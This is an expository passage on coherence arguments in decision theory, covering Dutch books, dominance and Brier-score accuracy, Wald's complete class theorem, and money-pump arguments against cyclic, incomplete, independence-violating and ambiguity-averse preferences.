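To see why, suppose the agent has a credence of 0 in something that could happen. It will then give away a ticket that pays £1 if that thing happens, which can't earn the agent anything and might cost it £1. Now suppose the agent has a positive credence in every state. Bets at its fair prices have an average payoff of zero, weighted by its credences, so no set of them can lose in some state and win in none, because the average would then be negative.

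Regularity is a strong requirement. An agent that conditionalizes on E has a credence of 1 in E from then on, so it must either stop counting the not-E states as possible or give up regularity. And if a dart can land on any point of a board, there are too many points to give each a positive probability without the total exceeding 1.

Strict and uniform dominance differ only when there are infinitely many states. An example is the lottery with a ticket for every whole number, where the agent has a credence of 0 that any given ticket will win. The agent's credences are merely finitely additive, meaning they obey the ordinary axioms but not countable additivity. Suppose a prize pays £1/n if ticket n wins, so £1 for ticket 1, £0.50 for ticket 2, and so on. Only finitely many tickets pay more than a penny, and the agent is certain that none of them will win, so the prize cannot be worth more than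 a penny to it. The same reasoning works for any positive sum, however small. The agent's fair price is therefore zero, and it will sell the prize for nothing and pay out £1/n in state n. Abstaining is better in every state, but there is no fixed positive amount by which it is at least that much better in all of them.

De Finetti's criterion permits this sale because, when there are infinitely many states, it rules out only uniform losses, meaning losses of at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (2014) that he needed this restriction to allow credences that are finitely but not countably additive. Agents with countably additive credences do not make such sales, because a bet that loses in every state has a negative expected value by their credences.

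### Sure loss without dominance, and dominance without loss

If an agent can abstain, a set of bets that loses in every state is strictly dominated, because abstaining does better in every state. If the agent can't abstain, it can face a sure loss and still have chosen as well as anyone could. Suppose a bookmaker can force the agent to buy one of two tickets, each costing £1.20. One pays £1 if it rains and the other pays £1 if it stays dry. The rain ticket loses £0.20 in rain and £1.20 in dry weather, and the dry ticket does the reverse. Neither ticket dominates the other, but the agent loses money whichever it buys and whatever the weather, even if its credences are impeccable.

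A dominated choice is not always a mistake, either. If someone will be given any whole number of pounds they ask for, every request they could make is dominated by a larger one. Schervish and colleagues report a referee's suggestion that dominance should count against a choice only if the menu contains an undominated option, which would excuse this person.

The philosopher Adam Elga devised two bets on a proposition H that show how an agent can choose badly and lose nothing.

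| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent regards any chance of H from 0.3 to 0.7 as possible, and accepts a bet only if it is favorable across that whole range. If the chance is 0.7, bet A averages 0.7 × (−$10) + 0.3 × $15 = −$2.50. Bet B averages the same if the chance is 0.3. So the agent refuses both bets, although accepting both would have earned it $5 whether or not H is true. The agent still keeps the money it started with, and the bookmaker gains nothing.

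No agent who has a single credence in H and values every dollar equally would turn down both bets. Bet A is favorable at any credence below 0.6 and bet B at any credence above 0.4, so at least one bet is favorable whatever the agent's credence.

How bad the refusal is depends on what the agent knows. If it hears about bet B only after refusing bet A, it never had a choice between $5 and nothing. If it knows that both bets are coming, it goes wrong only if it judges each one alone. When it compares the four combinations in the table, even the cautious Γ-maximin rule leads it to pick the one that guarantees $5.

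One might try to rule out the refusal by demanding more of an agent's prices than the avoidance of sure loss. The statistician Peter Walley did set a stronger standard for agents whose buying and selling prices differ. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, illustrates it with Jack, a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. Prize 1 pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Prize 2 pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. Jack will pay up to €5,000 for prize 1 and up to €4,000 for prize 2, and will not sell prize 2 for less than €6,000. No combination of deals at these prices guarantees a loss. But compare a deal he accepts with one he refuses:

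| | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy prize 1 for €5,000 (accepts) | +€5,000 | 0 | −€5,000 |
| Sell prize 2 for €5,000 (refuses) | +€5,000 | 0 | −€4,000 |

The deal Jack refuses weakly dominates the one he accepts, so his prices violate the standard Walley called coherence. The agent in Elga's example does not violate it, because Walley allowed a package to be worth more than the sum of its parts. That agent would pay up to $5 for the pair of bets but would have to be paid at least $2.50 to take either one alone.

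### Comparing forecasts with rival forecasts

De Finetti also had a test for credences that involves no bets. A forecaster announces a number for each proposition and receives a penalty, now called the Brier score, equal to the squared distance between that number and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). The forecasts fail if some rival forecasts for the same propositions have a total penalty that is lower in every state by at least some fixed amount.

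| Forecasts for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

So the 0.6/0.6 forecaster could have done better by 0.02 whatever the weather. The 0.5/0.5 forecaster also receives a penalty in both states, but cannot abstain, and no other forecast does better in both.

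The numbers have a geometric explanation. On the earlier plot of ticket prices, the two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the truth. The nearest point to (0.6, 0.6) on the line between them is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. Since the shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, Pythagoras's theorem gives the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either truth as 0.02 + 0.50, where 0.50 is the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that truth.

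Predd and colleagues use a generalization of this geometry to prove that, for any finite set of propositions, if forecasts violate the probability axioms, some forecasts that obey them have a lower penalty in every state. They also prove that if forecasts obey the axioms, no other forecasts have an equal or lower penalty in every state.

Their theorem covers every continuous penalty that is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by announcing their real credences. For someone with a credence of 0.6, announcing 0.6 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24 and announcing 0.65 has one of 0.2425. If the penalty were the distance from the truth instead of its square, the expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.47, so exaggerating would do better. The case against the 0.6/0.6 forecaster also fails under this penalty. That forecaster's total penalty is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 in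 either state, while any rival's penalties in the two states add up to 2, so no rival can get below 1 in both. Anyone who argues from forecasts to the probability axioms must therefore defend the choice of penalty.

De Finetti valued the Brier score because it rewards honesty, which his betting game does not. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.5, and it suspects its opponent's is 0.7. If the agent announces a price of £0.60 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, the opponent will buy, and the agent expects to make £0.10, whereas it expects to make nothing at the honest price of £0.50.

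The betting criterion compares a set of bets with abstaining, and the forecasting criterion compares a set of forecasts with other forecasts. As long as the sets are finite, de Finetti proved that the two criteria approve the same credences. With infinite sets they can disagree. An infinite set of bets costs the agent in the infinite lottery £1 for sure, but Schervish and colleagues show that its forecasts of 0 for every ticket remain undominated. Its total Brier penalty is 1 in every state, since it is wrong only about the winning ticket. Let a rival forecast qₙ for ticket n. If ticket n wins, the rival's penalty is

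1 − 2qₙ + (q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …).

The sum in brackets is positive unless every forecast is 0. If it is infinite, so is the rival's penalty. If it is finite, the forecasts qₙ shrink toward 0, so for all large enough n, 2qₙ is smaller than the sum and the rival's penalty exceeds 1. The rival does worse in those states, so it does not dominate.

The criteria agree again once we include conditional forecasts, which count only if their condition comes true. Schervish and colleagues use an example from the mathematician Lester Dubins, which we can picture with two machines. A fair coin toss determines which machine will display a whole number. Machine F shows 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. The agent has credence 0 that machine G will show any particular number. Its credence that F is running is 0.5 now, but conditionalizing on whatever number appears will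 make it certain of F. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from this agent for £0.50 that pays £1 if F is running, then sell it back for £1 once the number appears.

The agent's forecasts are also dominated. The agent forecasts 0.5 for F, and 1 for F given each number, so its total penalty is 0.25 if F is running and 1.25 if G is. Forecasting 0.75 throughout would reduce the penalty to 0.125 or 1.125, which is 0.125 less in every state. All merely finitely additive credences are dominated in this way for some infinite list of conditions, so an agent that wants to avoid dominance for every infinite set of conditional forecasts needs countable additivity.

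Reasonable credences can also be dominated when penalties are summed over infinitely many propositions. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, considers someone guessing at an unknown whole number, zero included, whose credence that it is at least N is 1/√(N + 1) for every N. These credences obey even countable additivity. But whatever the number is, infinitely many of the propositions are false, and their penalties of 1/(N + 1) add up to infinity. Someone who is certain that the number is 7 gets only finitely many propositions wrong, so their penalty is finite whatever the number is, and their credences strictly dominate the first person's. This is a good reason not to treat every dominated forecast as irrational. The totals stay finite if the propositions are given weights that shrink quickly enough, and Kelley shows that credences with a finite expected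 penalty are not strictly dominated if they obey countable additivity.

### The complete class theorem

None of these results concerns the choices of an agent that fails to maximize expected utility. For that, people usually cite the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Wald studied decision rules, which fix in advance what a statistician will do after each possible observation. In the theorem, a whole rule counts as one option, and its payoff in each state is an average over the observations that the state might produce. An option is Bayes if, for some credences in the states (a prior), it has the highest expected utility of all the available options. A class of options is complete if every option outside it is weakly dominated by one inside it. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, the Bayes options form a complete class.

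An example with two states is enough to show how the proof works. The choice is again between a rain ticket, a dry ticket and cash, but the cash is now £0.40 instead of £0.45, and utility equals money.

| Option | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| f: rain ticket | 1 | 0 |
| g: dry ticket | 0 | 1 |
| h: cash | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| m: toss a fair coin between f and g | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If f, g and h are the only options, the cash is undominated, because each ticket pays nothing in one of the states. Yet taking the cash does not maximize expected utility for any credence in rain, because whatever the credence, one of the tickets is worth at least 0.5. Seidenfeld points out that comparing options two at a time would not expose this failure, since the cash beats f for credences below 0.4 and beats g for credences above 0.6.

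Allowing a coin toss changes the result, because the toss averages 0.5 in both rain and dry weather, 0.1 more than the cash. The theorem is therefore true only if the agent can mix its options.

Now plot each option as a point, with its payoff in rain along the horizontal axis and its payoff in dry weather up the vertical one. The tickets sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cash at (0.4, 0.4). With coins of every bias, the agent can reach any point in the triangle between them. Abram Demski's essay *Complete Class* gives the proof in roughly these steps:

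1. Choose an undominated point x in the triangle. Every point that would dominate x lies above it, to its right, or both, and none of those points is in the triangle.
2. Neither the triangle nor the region of dominating points has any dents. A straight line can always separate two such shapes if they don't overlap, and here it passes through x.
3. The line cannot slope upward, or it would cut through the region of dominating points. So its equation is w₁ × (payoff in rain) + w₂ × (payoff in dry weather) = c, where neither w₁ nor w₂ is negative. Scale the equation so that w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.
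4. Treat w₁ and w₂ as credences in rain and dry weather. Every point on the line then has an expected utility of c, and nothing in the triangle lies beyond the line. So x has the highest expected utility available.

In this example, the undominated points are those on the edge from f to g. Between f and g, the separating line is the edge itself, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. At f the line can be steeper, so the credence in rain can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

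### Priors that leave out a state

The proof shows that every undominated option is Bayes for some prior. The converse holds if the prior gives every state a positive weight, since anything that dominated a Bayes option would then have a higher average. Rougier sets this argument as homework in *HW4, Theory of Inference 2016/7*. The converse can fail if a state has zero weight. An agent that is certain of rain gives dry weather no weight, so it is indifferent between f, which pays (1, 0), and an option that pays (1, −1). Both are Bayes by its credences, but f weakly dominates the other.

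When there are finitely many states and finitely many options to mix, every option falls into one of three classes:

| The option has the highest expected utility for… | Then… |
|---|---|
| no credences at all | some option or mixture strictly dominates it |
| some credences, but only ones that give a state zero | some option or mixture weakly dominates it, and nothing strictly dominates it |
| at least one set of credences that gives every state a positive number | nothing dominates it |

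In 1984, the economist David Pearce proved the result in the top row. So in the finite case, an option is undominated if and only if it is Bayes for some prior that gives every state positive probability. *There are no coherence theorems* states the complete class theorem in this form.

With infinitely many options, that statement can fail. Suppose the available payoffs fill a quarter of a disc, consisting of all pairs (a, b) with a, b ≥ 0 and a² + b² ≤ 1. Nothing dominates (1, 0), because every other point has a lower payoff in rain. But (1, 0) has the highest weighted average only if rain gets a weight of 1 and dry weather gets 0. With any positive weight on dry weather, however small, a point slightly further round the curve has a higher average.

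For general infinite problems, the usual theorem gives a less exact match. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states that, under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is either Bayes for some prior, which may give some states zero weight, or a limit of Bayes rules. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, restore an exact match by enlarging the number system. They prove that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for a prior that gives every state a positive weight, where some weights may be infinitesimal (greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number). An infinitesimal weight on dry weather is small enough to keep (1, 0) at the top of the quarter disc, because any ordinary step away from it loses an ordinary amount in rain for an infinitesimal gain. The weight is also large enough to break the tie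 between (1, 0) and (1, −1).

### What the theorem takes as given

To plot an option, we need a number for its outcome in each state. Duanmu and colleagues therefore define a decision problem to include a loss function, which assigns a number to every action in every state. Any two numbers can be compared, so the proof assumes from the start that the agent's preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive. *There are no coherence theorems* gives this as its main objection to using the theorem to argue for expected utility. Numbers cannot represent the preferential gap of the person with the apple and the orange, so the theorem does not apply to such people and cannot show that they will choose a dominated option.

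The theorem also assumes a way to evaluate coin tosses. Tossing a coin to choose between the tickets pays £0.50 in rain only on average, because the person who tosses ends up with £1 or nothing. If the state includes how the coin lands, the toss no longer dominates the cash. When it rains and the coin selects the dry ticket, the tosser gets nothing, while someone who took the cash has £0.40. *Complete Class* sketches a way to assume less. It starts from preferences in each state, derives utilities from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and then proposes to drop the independence axiom by including the coin in the state, arguing that violations of independence would then be dominated choices. But as the cash example shows, dominance alone cannot settle how to weigh a gain if the coin lands one way against a loss if it lands the other, so this derivation needs a further principle.

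The theorem gives a set of weights on the states, but these need not be anyone's beliefs. *Complete Class* points out that the same proof works if the axes stand for two people instead of two states. The weights then measure how much each person's interests count in a joint decision. The weights also need not be unique. For example, someone who takes the rain ticket might have any credence in rain from 0.5 up.

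The weights can also change from one decision to the next. In Elga's example, refusing bet A is best for any credence in H above 0.6, and refusing bet B is best for any credence below 0.4, so no single credence makes both refusals best. Neither refusal is dominated on its own, but refusing both bets is worse than accepting both. To get one set of credences for all of an agent's decisions, we have to treat the decisions as a single large choice and assume that the agent avoids dominated plans as well as dominated acts.

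### An attempt to derive more

The essay *Let's look for coherence theorems* examines whether avoiding dominance is enough to imply expected utility maximization when we assume much less about the agent. It considers one-player games with a hidden state, in which the player receives information turn by turn and acts in response. The player can rank some outcomes above others but may be unable to compare some pairs, and the outcomes have no utilities to begin with. One strategy dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every hidden state and better in at least one. The conjecture is that every undominated strategy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and some utilities that respect the player's ranking.

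A simple game is a counterexample. The hidden state is an integer. The player can either pass, which ends the game with a neutral outcome, or pick an integer. Picking the hidden integer gives a bad outcome, and picking any other gives a good one.

Passing is undominated, because every pick turns out badly in one hidden state. But passing never maximizes expected utility. Let the good outcome be better than the neutral one by a, and the bad outcome worse by b. Picking an integer with probability p then has an expected gain over passing of

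(1 − p) × a − p × b = a − p × (a + b),

which is positive whenever p is below a / (a + b). The probabilities of infinitely many integers cannot add up to more than 1, so some integer always has a probability that low. If the good outcome is a cookie worth 1 and the bad one is a death worth −1,000,000, the player need only find an integer with a probability below one in 1,000,001.

The counterexample works because the game satisfies few of the assumptions of Wald's theorem. If the player has those same utilities and can randomize, passing is strictly dominated. A player who picks at random from ten million integers has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of the bad outcome in any hidden state, so the average payoff is at least about 0.9. Someone who would not accept any chance of death for a cookie can still pass, but that preference violates continuity, and ordinary utilities cannot represent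 it.

One reader objected that the essay defines dominance too narrowly, since a player who refuses every bet that could possibly lose passes up money however good the odds are. The author replied that a stricter standard would have to refer to the odds, and the conjecture was partly meant to establish that such odds exist. According to the essay, the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for games of a single turn. That can be right only if there are finitely many options, because a player who can name any integer in one turn faces the same game as before. The essay leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

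## Money pumps: trading in steps to a worse position

Some agents can lose for certain without making a bet. For example, a coffee drinker might prefer cup A, with one lump of sugar, to cup B, with two, and prefer B to cup C, with three, but prefer C to A. The drinker is holding A when a waiter begins to offer swaps. They trade A for C, and then C for B. The waiter now offers A in return for B and a penny. They prefer A to B by more than a penny's worth, so they pay, and end up with the cup they started with and a penny less.

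The drinker ends up with a souring of cup A, a version that is certainly worse in one respect they care about and otherwise the same. This is the standard money pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* traces to a 1955 paper in which a dean sells a professor the same three job contracts in a circle, at $20 a swap.

### How foresight blocks the standard pump

A drinker who knows all three offers in advance can reason from the last one back to the first, a method called backward induction:

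1. At the third offer they would hold B, and they would pay the penny to get A.
2. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A minus a penny. They would be holding C at that point, and since they prefer C to A, they presumably also prefer it to A minus a penny. They would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, which they prefer to A. They accept, and stop there.

The drinker leaves with a cup they prefer to the original and has paid nothing.

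A plan alone does not achieve this. A "naive" chooser picks a plan with an acceptable outcome without asking whether they will stick to it. Such a drinker might plan to end up with cup B, get it after two trades, and then pay for A after all.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, rearranged the offers so that foresight leads the drinker to pay. The drinker again starts with cup A. The waiter makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the drinker accepts one. The first is to pay a penny to keep cup A and hear no more offers. The second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. The table follows the drinker's reasoning, which starts with the last offer.

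| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C | Accept |
| First: pay a penny to end the offers | A minus a penny | B | Accept |

So the drinker pays at once, although refusing all three offers would have left them with cup A for free.

An earlier pump, in which the waiter repeats any offer the drinker refuses, also worked against a drinker who looks ahead. But it required the drinker to trust their own future judgment even at points they could reach only by making a mistake, and someone who has just made a mistake may reasonably doubt that they will choose well next time. The upfront pump requires only that the drinker chooses rationally, and expects to, at points they can reach without a mistake. If they could reach the third offer without a mistake, they would take C there. But then refusing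 B at the second offer meant settling for C, which was a mistake, so they can't reach the third offer without one. Likewise, if they could reach the second offer without a mistake, they would take B there. But then refusing the first offer meant getting B instead of A minus a penny, which was also a mistake. The only choice that isn't a mistake is to pay at the start.

The loss can also be large. The waiter can add earlier offers to the sequence, each costing a penny more than the next. If the drinker would pay more than a penny to satisfy each preference in the cycle, however much they already have to pay, backward induction leads them to accept the first offer, even if it costs more than $1 million.

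### What the argument assumes

The drinker must know the whole sequence of offers in advance. Otherwise we could blame the loss on ignorance instead of on the preferences.

The pump also requires that the drinker be willing to pay some price for any option they prefer. If they preferred A to B but preferred B to A minus any sum, however small, they would never pay. This might be true of someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible units. For such people, Gustafsson would replace the payment with a chance of losing one unit. The pump then takes something from them only some of the time, but the person running it still risks nothing.

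Finally, each choice must depend only on what lies ahead. At the third offer, the drinker compares C with A and ignores the offers they have already refused. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability, and defenders of unusual preferences often reject it.

Under these assumptions, someone with cyclic preferences ends up paying. To conclude that the preferences are irrational, *Money-Pump Arguments* adds two principles. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. The second is that if preferences force you to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even if the first situation is unlikely to arise. Gustafsson says the argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

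### Worse by what measure?

It is not obvious that the drinker has ended up worse off. For each cup, there is another they prefer, so they have no settled ranking. Even if they had kept A, they would have missed out on C, which they prefer to A. They would have missed out on a cup they preferred whatever they did, so we can't identify that as their mistake.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in a discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* that it isn't clear what a dominated strategy would be when preferences are intransitive. Thornley replied that a strategy is dominated if it leads to an option that is worse in some respect than another available one and better in none. Making every trade fits this definition, because it leaves the drinker with A minus a penny, while making no trades would have left them with A. The reply works without an overall ranking of the cups because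 the two results differ only by a penny, and the drinker cares about pennies.

The baseline matters too. Suppose a waiter lets the drinker pick one of three trays and then one cup from it:

| Tray | Cups on it | The drinker takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus a penny, or B | A minus a penny |
| 2 | B minus a penny, or C | B minus a penny |
| 3 | C minus a penny, or A | C minus a penny |

Whichever tray the agent picks, they pay a penny for a cup they could have had for free from another tray. But if they came in with cup A and leave with cup C minus a penny, they may well prefer what they have now. The waiter has also had to give up a cup. Gustafsson therefore doesn't count this as a successful pump, which requires the agent to pay for something they could have *kept*.

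Unlike a Dutch book, a money pump needs no bets. The drinker is certain which cup each trade would bring, so even an agent with flawless credences can pay the penny. The relevant comparison is between paying at once and refusing every trade. Nobody has to profit from the upfront pump, since the drinker could throw the penny away and the waiter never has to hand over a cup.

Someone might object that the drinker could never really have kept cup A, because they could not make their later self refuse C. Gustafsson agrees that paying the penny is sensible for someone with these preferences. But the cyclic preferences are themselves at fault, because they are why the drinker can't count on keeping A.

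### Intransitivity without a cycle

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has no such cycle, because they prefer three lumps to one but are indifferent between neighboring cups. They are therefore free to refuse some of the swaps.

One way to pump this drinker is to break the ties with small charges. Suppose one lump is free, two cost a penny and three cost two pence. If a penny settles any tie, the drinker now prefers one lump to two and two to three. If the better taste is worth more than two pence, they still prefer three to one. The preferences form a cycle again, so the upfront pump works. But the assumption that a penny settles any tie is itself a small part of what transitivity requires. Gustafsson answers that if a penny doesn't settle the tie, the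 drinker's indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and a separate pump for completeness applies.

The other method uses gambles. Suppose a wheel stops on red, blue or green, and the color determines the cup:

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

G1 and G2 are equally good on red and on blue, but on green G1 gives three lumps and G2 gives one. So the drinker should prefer G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, they should prefer G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, so their preferences form a cycle.

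Mongin raised two problems for this method. First, the agent may be certain that the wheel won't stop on one of the colors, which breaks the cycle. Second, preferences may depend on the event. Mongin imagines a rock climber who is choosing between three peaks for next year and can tell two climbs apart only if their heights differ enough. All three climbs will be equally dull if the climber is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if the climber is in poor shape, so any difference between them matters only if the climber is in fair shape. If the climber's fitness replaces the wheel, only one of the three comparisons between gambles gives a strict preference, so there is no cycle. Adding a colored wheel doesn't help, because the climber's fitness is still uncertain whatever color comes up. The method is therefore valid but limited in scope.

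Shah offered a short theorem about transitivity in a discussion with Thornley. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, someone would have to pay it to move from 3 back to 1. Shah acknowledged that this assumes completeness, because the agent has a definite price for every move. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it supports only a ban on cycles, and that a money pump for full transitivity seems to need completeness.

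### The pump for independence

Suppose a gambler prefers $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which violates independence. The gambler already holds the one-in-three chance, which is settled in two stages. First, a croupier rolls a die. The gambler gets nothing on a 5 or 6, and a coin toss for $3 million on a 1, 2, 3 or 4.

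Before the roll, the croupier promises to make no further offers if the gambler pays $1. If the gambler refuses and the die then shows 1 to 4, the croupier will offer to replace the coin toss with $1 million for sure. The gambler knows they would accept. Refusing to pay would therefore give them a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even at a cost of $1, so they pay.

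| Plan | Die shows 5 or 6 | Die shows 1–4, coin wins | Die shows 1–4, coin loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 | −$1 | $3 million − $1 | −$1 |
| Refuse both offers | 0 | $3 million | 0 |
| Refuse to pay, then take the $1 million | 0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Refusing both offers would leave the gambler exactly $1 better off in every state than paying, so the gambler has chosen a strictly dominated plan. Paying the dollar only prevents a choice they would otherwise make later.

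This pump works against people whose preference reverses when we mix in the chance of nothing. People whose preference turns into indifference also violate independence. To extend the pump to them, Gustafsson reduces the $1 million prize by an amount small enough that they still prefer the reduced prize to the coin toss. They are indifferent between the chance of the full $1 million and the chance of $3 million, and the chance of the reduced prize is worse than the chance of the full one. They therefore prefer the chance of $3 million to the chance of the reduced prize, so their preference reverses. This step uses transitivity, and ruling out every violation of independence also requires completeness.

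### Continuity has only a near-pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* offers no full money pump for continuity. Suppose someone prefers one candy bar to two bars with any risk of death, but prefers two bars minus a small bite to one bar. They would then give up the bite to remove the risk, and the bite is the same size whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

The payment helps only in the very unlikely state where the person would otherwise have died. Because it helps there, two bars minus a bite are not a souring of two bars with a risk. However small the risk becomes, there is always a state in which paying was better, so the person never faces a sure loss, and refusing to pay never dominates paying.

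To argue that these preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs another principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for something arbitrarily unlikely to make a difference. He allows that this may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what you could have kept. He also considers the opposite case, in which someone will pay a fixed sum for even the smallest chance of a prize. If they reply that the prize is infinitely valuable to them, he answers that they should then pay *any* finite sum for a tiny increase in the chance, which he finds fanatical. Most people would probably agree with him about the prize. It is less clear that someone who will pay a little to avoid any risk of death has made a mistake, and Bales uses this difference between the cases in discussing AI systems.

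### Pumps that can run again

Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, sorts pumps by whether they can be repeated. A strong money pump returns both parties to the situation they started in, except for the payment, and no lottery has paid out along the way. The waiter can therefore go round the circle of cups repeatedly, charging a penny each time. A weak money pump leaves the agent where it would have been if it had never traded, minus the payment, but a lottery may have paid out in the meantime, so the pump works once per lottery.

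For example, suppose the gambler starts with a two-in-three chance of $1 million and pays $1 to swap it for a one-in-three chance of $3 million. If the die shows 1 to 4, they now hold a coin toss for $3 million, which they swap for $1 million. If it shows 5 or 6, they have nothing. Either way they are $1 poorer than if they had never traded, and the croupier needs a new lottery to repeat the trades.

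Armstrong proved that an agent whose preferences are complete, continuous and unaffected by the wording of an offer is immune to strong pumps if and only if those preferences are transitive. If they are transitive, the agent is immune to weak pumps if and only if they also satisfy independence. In these results, a trade is acceptable if the agent does not disprefer it when considering it alone. Armstrong notes that an agent that violates independence can foresee the pump and compensate. For example, the gambler who foresees the second swap knows that the first one gains them nothing.

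### A pump for agents who dislike unknown chances

Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, whichever side they take. Economists call them ambiguity-averse. The cautious Γ-maximin rule produces this behavior, although it protects an agent from sure loss if the agent can decline to bet.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that such agents are still open to a money pump. Suppose the agent regards any chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6 as possible. Under Γ-maximin, a £1 ticket on heads is worth £0.50 and a £1 ticket on red is worth £0.40. Suppose also that someone will announce whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the heads ticket pays exactly when the ball is red. If they don't, it pays exactly when the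 ball is black. The coin and the urn are independent, so after either announcement the chance that the heads ticket wins could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and its value falls to £0.40.

The pump uses this predictable fall in value:

1. The agent holds a heads ticket with a penny charge attached, worth £0.49. It may pay a second penny to keep the ticket and end the matter, which leaves it with something worth £0.48.
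2. If it declines, it hears the announcement, and may then swap the heads ticket and its charge for a red ticket.
3. After either announcement the heads ticket with its charge is worth £0.39 and the red ticket £0.40, so it would swap.
4. Declining therefore amounts to holding a red ticket, which is worth £0.40 now. The agent pays the second penny, although it could have kept the ticket without paying it.

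The general proof assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, and that the agent ignores states ruled out by what it has learned. It does not depend on Γ-maximin. An agent cannot escape the pump by still preferring heads to red after hearing that there was no match. When there is no match, the red ticket pays exactly when a tails ticket does, and the heads ticket pays exactly when a black ticket does, so the agent would now prefer black to tails. Before the announcement it preferred tails to black, so the pump works with those tickets instead.

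Elga and Gustafsson caution that to conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational, we would also need to show that agents without it are safe from money pumps. Kemeny and Lehman's theorem provides the corresponding result for Dutch books.

### Sticking to a plan

The coffee drinker could decide to refuse every offer and then do so. This policy is called resolute choice, and its best-known defender is the philosopher Edward McClennen. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines several versions of the policy and rejects them all as answers to the money-pump argument.

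If resolute drinkers still prefer C to A at the third offer, they act against their own preference by refusing C. Gustafsson considers that irrational, because a preference is supposed to take into account everything the agent cares about. A defender can say that the plan gave a better result than no plan. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan at the start, but at the third offer the choice is between keeping A and getting C.

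Perhaps adopting the plan changes the drinker's preferences, so that they now prefer A to everything else. Then they keep the penny, but only by giving up their cyclic preferences, and the argument's conclusion was that they should give them up. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes them unable to accept later offers. Binding themselves in this way was not an option in the original problem, and a waiter could charge enough for it to make it unattractive.

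These replies may show that a resolute drinker with cyclic preferences is irrational, but not that the drinker loses anything. A drinker who refuses cup C despite preferring it still leaves the café with cup A and all their money.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

The drinker might say they prefer A minus a penny to B, but don't prefer "A minus a penny *when I could have kept A for free*" to B. Describing outcomes this way lets them refuse the first offer without acting against any preference.

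Sometimes it is plainly right to describe the options more finely. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. The apparent cycle disappears once we separate staying home when the alternative is mountaineering, which might make them a coward, from staying home when the alternative is Rome, which would not. Armstrong makes a similar point about people who pay because uncertainty makes them nervous. Depending on how we model them, a trader has either money-pumped them or sold them relief from worry.

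If we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we liked, though, no behavior would violate an axiom. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. He argues that it is not rational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped, because by then the lost chance to keep cup A for free is a sunk cost.

In the upfront pump, the drinker pays at the first offer, before losing anything. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can already predict that they won't keep A, so they should treat it as lost. This reply is awkward because he faults the drinker for not keeping A when they could have. He also acknowledges that limiting what an agent may rationally care about departs from a purely formal theory of choice. Anyone who wants decision theory to be neutral about an agent's aims therefore has a reason to resist his argument.

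### Offers that never end

A third objection is that money pumps also work on people with perfectly good preferences. Suppose someone who prefers more money to less gets an endless series of offers, each adding £1 to what they have. They can stop at any point and keep the total, but if they accept every offer, they must give it all back and pay £1 more. Accepting each offer looks better than stopping, so a person who considers the offers one at a time accepts them all and loses £1.

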